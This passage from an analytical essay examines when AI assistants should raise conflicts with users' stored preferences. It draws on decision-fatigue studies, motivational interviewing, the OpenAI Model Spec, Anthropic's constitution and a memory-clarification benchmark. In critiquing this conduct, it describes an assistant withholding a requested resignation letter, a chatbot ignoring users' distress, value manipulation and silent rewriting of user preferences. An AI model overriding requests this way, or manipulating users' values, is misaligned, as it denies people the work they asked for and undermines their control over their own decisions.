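These calculations assume that a tired or stressed person chooses differently. It seems obvious, but the evidence is mixed.

Researchers can test whether stress makes people favour immediate rewards by offering them a choice between a small sum of money now and a larger one later. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 experiments that offered such choices to people put under stress, for example by giving a speech to a panel or holding a hand in icy water. On average, stress had no significant effect. The estimate was −0.18 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.57 to 0.20, so a modest effect remains possible. A 2014 review had found a moderate to large shift towards immediate rewards, but it included studies that only compared people with more and less stressful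 lives, who may also differ in other ways.

Stress may affect some parts of a decision and leave others intact. In a gambling task in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, stressed participants adjusted their bets to the odds less well than others did. The groups did not differ on any other measure in that task, including how quickly they took in information. The paper concludes that stress increases risk-taking, but a difference on one measure out of several is limited evidence for that claim.

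Research on *decision fatigue*, the idea that making many decisions worsens later ones, is similarly divided. One study found that judges granted parole more often in the morning and after a food break, though critics argue that it overestimated the effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate on days when they issued many.

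Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested for decision fatigue more strictly in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, which studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. Before the main analysis, they published their predictions that tired nurses would fall back on their usual urgency rating and would choose higher ratings to be safe. They compared nurses finishing a morning shift with nurses who had just started an afternoon one, while both groups were answering calls. They also compared ratings before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

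None of these studies asked tired people what they value, so the 80 percent in Maya's example is only an assumption. A nurse rating a call also has training and a fixed scale, whereas Maya would have to think about her family and her job. Still, the findings are a reason not to dismiss what she says because it is late. The extra burden of a badly timed question is better established than any loss of judgement. It is also a more respectful reason to wait, because the assistant can spare her a question without deciding that she doesn't know what she values.

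### Pointing out a discrepancy without a confrontation

Counsellors have long had to raise gaps between what people value and what they do, often with clients who are ashamed or under strain. In *motivational interviewing*, which the psychologist William Miller first described in 1983 for problem drinkers, the counsellor tries to have clients describe the gap themselves. The counsellor would ask what matters most to the client and how drinking fits with it, whereas a confrontational counsellor might say, "You claim to care about your children, but look at how much you drink."

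Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) compared the two styles in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking*, a trial with 42 drinkers. Clients resisted more when the counsellor was confrontational, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they drank afterwards. Across all the sessions, however, the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). Confrontation may have made things worse, or the clients who were least willing to change may have provoked more confrontation.

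Larger reviews are also mixed. Lundahl and colleagues (2010) combined 119 studies and found that motivational interviewing had a small benefit, 0.28 standard deviations, over weak alternatives such as a waiting list or a leaflet. Its advantage over other specific treatments was 0.09 and not statistically significant. The case for the gentler style is therefore that it provokes less resistance, not that it reliably changes more behaviour.

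Less resistance may be enough for an assistant, because it aims to understand Maya rather than change her. It could ask, "You've mentioned wanting Sundays with your family. How does this shift fit in?" She can then explain the colleague, the car payments or the change of heart. The question still suggests that the shift ought to fit with her family Sundays, so it is less neutral than asking whether the shift is a one-off. Also, clients in these trials had agreed to discuss their problem, whereas Maya only wanted a shift accepted.

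Motivational interviewers often ask permission before raising a sensitive point, and an assistant can do the same. It could ask Maya, "Can I check something about your Sundays, now or at the weekend?" She can answer quickly, and she can say if she is too tired, so the assistant doesn't have to guess.

### Guessing how the user feels

A user's state is hard to guess, even with sensors. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered difficult general-knowledge questions while a system recorded their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin, which changes with arousal. The system learned each person's usual patterns and offered an explanation when it predicted that they were struggling. When it adjusted its timing to the person's state, answer accuracy rose from 41 to 62 percent. The share of moments when people needed help and the system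 failed to detect it fell from 50.9 to 22.9 percent.

So the best version still missed more than one in five needs, even with sensors attached and only one narrow kind of difficulty to detect. False alarms could be a bigger problem for Maya. Suppose she is exhausted one evening in ten, and a detector catches 77 percent of those evenings but also raises a false alarm on 20 percent of the others. Only 30 percent of its warnings would be correct. An assistant that relied on them would mostly postpone questions, or doubt her answers, on evenings when she was fine.

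Language models can also misjudge when people are available. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) repeated a smart-speaker field study using simulated residents. They agreed to talk far more often than the real residents did while sleeping or washing, and far less often while resting or doing chores, or just after coming home. The researchers concluded that people's thoughts and emotions, as well as their activity, may affect when they respond. A developer who tuned the timing of questions on simulated users could therefore choose the wrong moments.

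Sometimes a user says how they feel and the assistant fails to act on it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite press reports of people who told a chatbot about growing distress and lack of sleep during days of intense conversation, while the chatbot carried on in the same enthusiastic tone. Better sensors wouldn't have helped these users. Because the reports describe severe cases, they can't show how often models overlook distress.

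Monitoring someone's state is intrusive as well as unreliable. To find out whether Maya is exhausted, the assistant might track her typing, her sleep and the tone of her messages, and she may mind that more than being asked an awkward question. It would also add entries to the user model, such as "often overwhelmed in the evenings", that could be wrong or remain after the bad month that produced them. It is safer to rely on what she says and on plain facts, such as the end of a twelve-hour shift, and to use guesses about her mood only to postpone questions that can wait. The assistant should never refuse her request because of such a guess.

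### Letting users decide in advance

Users can remove much of this guesswork by deciding in advance what the assistant should raise, when, and how firmly. Anderson and colleagues propose that assistants for personal matters offer three roles. The last column applies each role to Maya.

| Role | What the user asks for | What the assistant might do with the June shift |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | "Do it" | Accepts it and says nothing about her other Sundays |
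| Collaborator | "Think with me" | Accepts it, then asks how she would like to handle other Sundays |
| Coach | "Challenge me" | Reminds her of her January remark before accepting, and asks how the shift fits with it |

They think current assistants act as a concierge by default, even when people want something else. They propose that an assistant start with a nudge, move on to a challenge and, when the stakes are high, suggest outside help. Acting as a coach, Maya's assistant might mention her January remark at the first shift and ask about the pattern after the sixth. If she described weeks of lost sleep, it might suggest that she talk to someone she trusts. At each step, the assistant would give a short reason based on her stated goals, and she could overrule it or change its role.

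This position paper doesn't test the roles. It considers the objection that a coach would impose its own values, and replies that users choose the role and can leave it at any time. It also concedes that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels steer people too. "Coach" sounds more admirable than "concierge", so some people may choose it because they feel they ought to want a challenge.

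A single choice of role may also be too coarse. The programmers in Kuo and colleagues' study disagreed about how often the assistant should speak, and one wanted to choose which subjects it raised, such as security or readability. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) found that writers wanted to shape both the kind of help they received and its timing. Maya might want an immediate warning about anything that affects her son's health, a monthly question about her Sundays, and silence about her diet.

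Advance settings can become outdated. If Maya chooses the coach in January, when she is full of resolve, she may be sick of it by June. If she says one night, "Just accept it, I can't talk about this now," the assistant should accept the shift and stop challenging her for the evening. It shouldn't conclude from one tired sentence that she no longer wants a coach, but it should add the setting to the list for her next review.

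## What do developers ask of their assistants, and what do the assistants do?

Maya can choose a role for her assistant only if its developer offers her the choice. Otherwise, its behaviour depends largely on instructions that the developer wrote and trained the model to follow. OpenAI publishes its instructions as the *Model Spec*, a long set of rules with sample conversations, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies want the assistant to mention a possible conflict with what the user cares about, then do what the user decides. Both documents are much less clear about what the assistant should remember afterwards.

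### OpenAI's rule on guessing and asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025 edition) requires the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, which is the value-of-information comparison without the numbers. Trivial questions waste the user's time, so the assistant should usually make its best guess and mention the assumption. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. But it should also take into account that some mistakes, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse, are hard to undo.

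The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* made the rule more precise. The assistant should first try to fill gaps from the context or from sources it trusts, such as the user's files, and ask only if it is still unsure. It can take any step the request logically requires, as long as it tells the user what it is doing. It should get confirmation before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply. Maya's June request requires the assistant to accept one shift but doesn't imply offering her manager other Sundays. Under this rule, the assistant would have to ask her before offering them, even if it thought she would probably agree.

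In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents, which carry out tasks on the user's behalf (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Before a long task, the agent should agree with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to check. OpenAI also warns against asking for too many confirmations, because users may get into the habit of approving everything. This worry is reasonable, since people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked recommendations much less carefully after answering questions.

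To avoid needless questions, OpenAI also wants the assistant to generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want. This default is less helpful to people with unusual preferences and, as in Park and colleagues' model, can fail the same people repeatedly. Anything the user has indicated overrides the default, so Maya's January remark should count for more than what most employees want, though this helps her only if the assistant still has the remark.

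### "Highlight possible misalignments"

In the Model Spec guideline "Highlight possible misalignments", OpenAI tells the assistant to simply help with the task in most situations. If the assistant believes the conversation may conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, it should point this out briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision once they understand the concern. The aim is to clear up a possible misunderstanding, so the assistant shouldn't try to persuade the user or keep returning to the subject. OpenAI says the assistant should speak up because silently working around a discrepancy can make it seem to have a hidden agenda.

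The rule's wording barely changed between the February and October 2025 editions of the Model Spec. In both, it is a guideline, the Spec's weakest level of authority, so users can override it without saying so outright. If Maya brushes aside a reminder about her Sundays, the assistant already has grounds to stop reminding her.

Under the guideline, the assistant should also assume that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. This assumption makes sense in OpenAI's example of a user who thinks the Earth is flat, whom the assistant corrects gently and then leaves alone. It is less useful for Maya, because "self-improvement" could mean a promotion or more patience with her children. An assistant that chooses a meaning itself may present its own values as hers.

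The October 2025 edition added an example that relies on memory. A user fed up with missing promotions wants a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant recalls that the user's priorities included saving for a home and having a stable income. It says it wants to pause before drafting the letter, explains that quitting without other income could delay the down payment, and suggests alternatives. OpenAI marks a reply that simply provides the letter as a violation.

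The assistant is right to mention the savings and to say where its concern comes from. But it does not need to hold back the letter, because the user can read the warning before deciding whether to send it. The assistant also suggests other paths before asking whether the user has a new job lined up, and a new job would remove most of the problem. A better reply would contain the letter and one sentence about the down payment. For Maya, the equivalent is to accept the shift and mention the other Sundays, unless accepting it would be final and she might not realise that.

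### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that faithfulness now means understanding what people intend and value as well as following their words. The new version keeps the idea behind the older guideline. According to a comparison of the two versions by the blogger thezvi, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should check with people if it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection.

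A new section, "Consider context carefully", covers memory and personalisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describe several of the edition's examples. The last column applies each example to Maya.

| Situation | What the model should do | A similar case for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| A user who has said that predictable hours matter compares job offers | Use that priority, but make the assumption visible and let the user correct it | Compare two jobs on the stated assumption that she wants Sundays free |
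| A user who asked for help to stop ordering sweets on impulse orders a chocolate fondant | Ask one simple question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception | Ask about the shift before accepting it, if she had asked the assistant to guard her Sundays |
| The same user orders cupcakes for their child's class | Order them without asking | Accept a Sunday shift for a weekend when her family is away |
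| A committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision | Give both sides' arguments, unless the user has asked for a partisan view | Tell her honestly whether refusing Sundays could hurt her chances of promotion |

The cupcake example shows how an instruction's scope depends on its purpose. The user wanted protection from their own impulses, so the instruction doesn't apply to a treat for a class of children, even though the words "sweets" and "order" match. An assistant that only matched words would ask an unnecessary question.

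According to Clubic, OpenAI also wants the model to help people think, for instance before they send an angry email, without ever mistaking its prediction of what they want for a decision they have made. For the same reason, a simulated answer from Maya was a poor substitute for a real one.

thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That is a fair criticism of the sweets. The user asked for the help in advance, the question is quick, and the cupcakes are obviously for someone else. Suppose the user orders a fondant three times in a week and confirms the exception each time. The assistant could keep asking, or it could conclude that the user has given up on the rule, and the example supports either. Maya's case is harder still, because she never asked for any help with her Sundays.

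The new edition also gives users more control over how cautious the model is. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction from the user can override it. thezvi regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. If Maya tells the assistant to stop checking with her about her rota, she now has clearer grounds to expect it to comply. But she may have meant only that the questions were annoying, and may still want to hear about anything surprising.

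### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and character than on separate rules, and thezvi thinks OpenAI's latest revision has widened the difference between the two companies' approaches. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what people want from the current exchange, the deeper goals behind their request, and their unstated standards. It also asks Claude to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives and to give some weight to their long-term wellbeing.

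Anthropic illustrates this with programming. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it needn't fix them. If the person wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern and should then do it their way. In Maya's case, Claude could mention her January remark, and it would accept the shift if she still wanted it.

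Under the constitution, Claude should also not assume too much about what people "really" want, and it should ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous. This limit matters because nearly any request can look like a betrayal of some deeper goal if the assistant is free to choose the goal. The constitution doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, though, and one sentence from January is weaker evidence of what Maya wants than a program full of bugs is of what a programmer wants.

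When Claude works alone on a long task, waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time. Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. The best time to stop for confirmation is just before an action that could be destructive. This fits the earlier advice to ask about Maya's Sundays before booking her summer.

Anthropic has another test that could apply to quiet updates. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant could easily tell a user, "I stopped recommending restaurants in Singapore because you're back home." It would be more awkward to tell Maya, "I decided in June that your family mattered less to you, so I've been offering you for Sundays." If the assistant would hesitate to say that, it should have asked her first.

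### What the rules leave open about memory

Even if the assistant follows either company's instructions perfectly, it still has to decide what to do with the January entry after it mentions the mismatch, Maya says "Yes, go ahead", and it accepts the shift. It could keep the entry, add an exception, mark it as doubtful or replace it. All four are consistent with respecting her decision about the shift.

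The examples that Infobae and Clubic report from OpenAI's new section on context are about using a memory or keeping it private. In one, the model emails a user's colleagues about changing restaurants and mentions dietary restrictions without revealing that the user is pregnant. None of the examples requires the model to decide whether a memory is still true. Anthropic's advice about deeper goals likewise concerns what Claude should do for the person, and gives no procedure for revising a stored belief about them.

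A broader rule on honesty may cover part of this. In its October 2025 edition, OpenAI asked the assistant to be forthright about its actions, especially those that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Dropping Maya's Sunday rule would probably be both, so the assistant should tell her, while removing an old trip to Singapore would be neither. But this is an inference from a general rule, and the rule may not apply to every part of the product. A background process writes much of ChatGPT's memory between conversations, when the user isn't there to be told.

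Older advice from interface design addresses the problem more directly. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft that included Horvitz, set out 18 guidelines for products that use AI. They had 49 design practitioners test the guidelines on 20 popular products. Several of the 18 bear on Maya's case:

| Guideline | What it would mean for Maya |
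|---|---|
| Time services according to the user's current task and surroundings | Wait until she has finished her email before asking |
| When unsure of the user's goal, disambiguate or offer a more limited service | Ask about her Sundays, or accept the one shift and leave the others alone |
| Update and adapt cautiously | Don't go from "never on Sundays" to "any Sunday" after one shift |
| Convey how the user's actions will affect what the system does later | "I'll treat this as a one-off. Your other Sundays stay free." |
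| Notify users about changes | Tell her if the assistant later starts offering her for Sundays |

The fourth guideline fills much of the gap that OpenAI and Anthropic leave. Maya may think she is accepting a single shift, while the assistant treats her acceptance as evidence about every future Sunday. Telling her at the time would let her object, as would the brief notices proposed in *FORGETMENOT*. Amershi and colleagues wrote before assistants were based on large language models, when a product might learn which emails or songs a person liked. Following the guideline is harder now, since one message can change many parts of a user model and an assistant can't announce every change. It could announce only those that would alter what it does for Maya.

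### Can models tell when they need to ask?

Written rules describe how developers want their models to behave, but CNA notes OpenAI's warning that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Researchers have started to measure this gap. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their developers' published specifications and found that compliance differed by up to 20 percent between developers. It covers a wide range of rules, so it can't show whether a model responds appropriately to a remark like Maya's.

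The Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in August 2026, comes closer. Each item gives the model an earlier exchange, a possible memory drawn from it, and a later situation in which the memory might be useful. The model has to choose whether to store the information, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. For example, if someone has said they always prefer dark mode, the model should store the preference. If the user says "Make it like last time" when several earlier documents would fit, it should ask which one they mean.

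The researchers wrote 140 of these scenarios and held back 70 for the test. Two people who hadn't written the scenarios labelled the test items independently and agreed on 94 percent of them, and a third person settled the rest. Under the final labels, the assistant should use the information once in 22 cases, store it in 18, check a source in 18 and ask the user in 12.

They tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B. They tested each model under three conditions: with only the definitions of the four actions, with five rules added, and with four worked examples. The first figure in each table cell is how often the model identified that it should check a source, and the second is how often it identified that it should ask the user.

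| Model | Definitions only | With rules | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% / 50% | 94% / 75% | 94% / 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% / 50% | 100% / 67% | 94% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% / 0% | 94% / 8% | 83% / 33% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 72% / 42% | 89% / 25% | 83% / 33% |

In all 12 combinations, the model was better at recognising the need to check a source than the need to ask a question. But only three of the differences, two for Qwen and one for Gemma, were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 items called for a question, so a single answer changes the score on those items by about eight points. The items also differed in content and difficulty, so the result may partly reflect which items the researchers wrote.

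Some of the high first figures come from choosing to check too often. With definitions only, Haiku chose to check a source 36 times, although only 18 items called for it. It found 17 of the 18, but a model that chooses to check half of all items will rarely miss one that needs it. Qwen made the more worrying error. Without rules or examples, it never chose to ask and stored seven of the 12 ambiguous items as lasting facts.

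The rules raised Haiku's overall accuracy from 63 to 86 percent, but they were incomplete. They instructed models to ask when it was unclear what a reference meant, how broadly something applied or how long a preference would last. They didn't cover conflicts between statements, second-hand preferences or old preferences that might have expired, although the people labelling the items had instructions about all three. Maya's case is a conflict with a preference that may have expired, so the results can't show how well these models would handle it with complete instructions. Li and colleagues have written such instructions but haven't tested them.

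Better prompting seems to help. A larger test set added 70 items in matched pairs, where a change in the evidence changes the right action. On this set, Qwen identified 7 percent of the cases that called for a question when prompted with definitions only, 41 percent with the rules and 52 percent with examples. The added items came from templates that followed the benchmark's rules, which probably made them easier for a model given those rules.

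The benchmark is also more predictable than real life. Its scenarios fall into seven categories, such as stable preferences and one-off corrections. Always choosing the most common answer for a scenario's category would have been right 80 percent of the time. Sonnet scored 81 percent when given only definitions. The models couldn't see the categories, but they may have picked up the same patterns from the wording.

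### Choosing a label and using a tool

An assistant in a real product acts by calling a tool that saves a memory, searches a source or sends the user a question. When Li and colleagues gave the models four such tools in place of labels, the models' choices changed a great deal. The counts of questions below follow from the precision and recall figures in the paper, and the correct number of questions was 12.

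| Model | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy with tools | Same choice both times | Questions with labels (correct) | Questions with tools (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 51% | 57% | 9 (6) | 24 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 53% | 57% | 7 (6) | 20 (6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 34% | 23% | 0 (0) | 8 (1) |
| Gemma4-E4B | 63% | 16% | 24% | 8 (5) | 0 (0) |

The drops in accuracy were significant for every model except Haiku. With tools, the Claude models asked nearly three times as many questions but found almost no more of the cases that needed one. Gemma stopped asking questions and saved 41 of the 70 items to memory.

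The tools alone may not have caused this. The two prompts also differed in wording and in how they described the model's role, and neither included the five rules. The experiment shows that a model's answer on a form is weak evidence of what it will do with a functioning memory. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant will ask Maya about her Sundays has to test it with the tools and instructions of the finished product. Even the tool version recorded only the model's choice. It saved no memories, and no user answered a question.

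### How often a question is right

The researchers also took 40 messages from a public collection of real conversations and discarded four that didn't support the suggested memory. For each of the remaining 36, they imagined that the information came up again 30 days later. The labellers judged that in 21 cases the assistant should use the information once, in seven it should store it, in six it should check a source, and in only two it should ask the user.

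Assistants should seldom ask if that proportion holds in general, but it may not. Two cases out of 36 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 18 percent, and messages to a general chatbot include many tasks that reveal nothing lasting about the person. The labellers also found real messages harder to judge than invented ones, and chose the same action for only 74 percent of the items both considered usable. A better model therefore wouldn't remove all the difficulty in deciding when to ask, because some of it comes from the cases themselves.

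The small open models missed both cases that called for a question, under every prompt. We can infer very little from two examples about how often they would miss such cases. The Claude models didn't take this part of the test.

All these labels depend on an assumption about which mistake is worse. When storing something and a more cautious action seem equally justified, the benchmark counts the cautious action as correct. Li and colleagues reason that a wrong memory can affect many later conversations, while the user at least sees an unnecessary question. They didn't measure how much harm either mistake does, and they acknowledge that some applications may need a different balance.

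If the assistant is cautious about new entries and doesn't record that Maya is available on Sundays, it will keep applying the January rule, and she may keep losing shifts she never hears about. Such caution is a good default when the memory is empty. When a new statement conflicts with an old entry, the assistant should be equally cautious about both, which usually means asking the user before relying on either for anything important.

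### Unrequested arguments

Assistants can also fail by raising too much. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, has drafted text that would have an AI raise considerations a user may have missed. This goes further than raising a mismatch, since the consideration needn't come from anything the user has said. It could help Maya if she didn't know that a sixth shift would reduce a benefit she relies on, but reminding her that children grow up fast is harder to defend.

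*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite concern. It scores assistants on six ways of supporting people's control over their own lives, including asking clarifying questions and avoiding value manipulation. Language models generate the simulated users' messages and score the replies. Support was low to moderate across the assistants tested. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the weakest at avoiding value manipulation, the behavior that matters most to Maya. A single score for "supporting agency" would have hidden that weakness.

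The rubric for value manipulation penalises counterarguments that the user didn't ask for. Taken literally, this could discourage assistants from raising mismatches at all. Suppose Maya writes, "I'm putting work first this year. Tell my manager I can do Sundays." Two possible replies both mention a reason to hesitate:

- "Many parents later regret the time they missed. Have you thought about what this will mean for your children?"
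- "I'll tell her. I still have a note from January that you keep Sundays for your family. Shall I delete it?"

The first reply is the assistant's own argument against Maya's new priority, so a penalty is appropriate. In the second, the assistant reports what it has on file and asks for a decision it needs, without questioning her priority. She can answer in one word. A rubric that separated these replies would test whether the point came from the user's own statements, whether the assistant made it only once, and whether the assistant then did what the user wanted.

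OpenAI's resignation letter example falls between the two. The concern comes from the user's own stated goals, but the assistant delays the letter and argues for alternatives. A judge applying the HumanAgencyBench rubric would probably mark this reply down, although OpenAI presents it as correct. A developer who trained a model on both standards would reward and punish the same behaviour. The conflict mostly disappears if the assistant writes the letter and mentions the savings in one sentence.

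### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Benchmarks use invented situations, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) includes data from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Most often, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches.

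This is encouraging because it suggests that an agent can notice uncertainty during real work without waiting for someone to step in. But the comparison doesn't show whether the questions were worth asking, and people may interrupt rarely because they aren't watching closely. A choice between two ways of writing a program is also much easier to recognise than a conflict between a request and something the user said five months ago, so an agent could ask often about code and never mention Maya's Sundays.

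How often an assistant asks for clarification can also change with its reasoning setting, even if its instructions stay the same. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests of REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification at higher reasoning settings. Developers who raise an assistant's reasoning setting should therefore recheck how often it asks and whether it asks about the right things.
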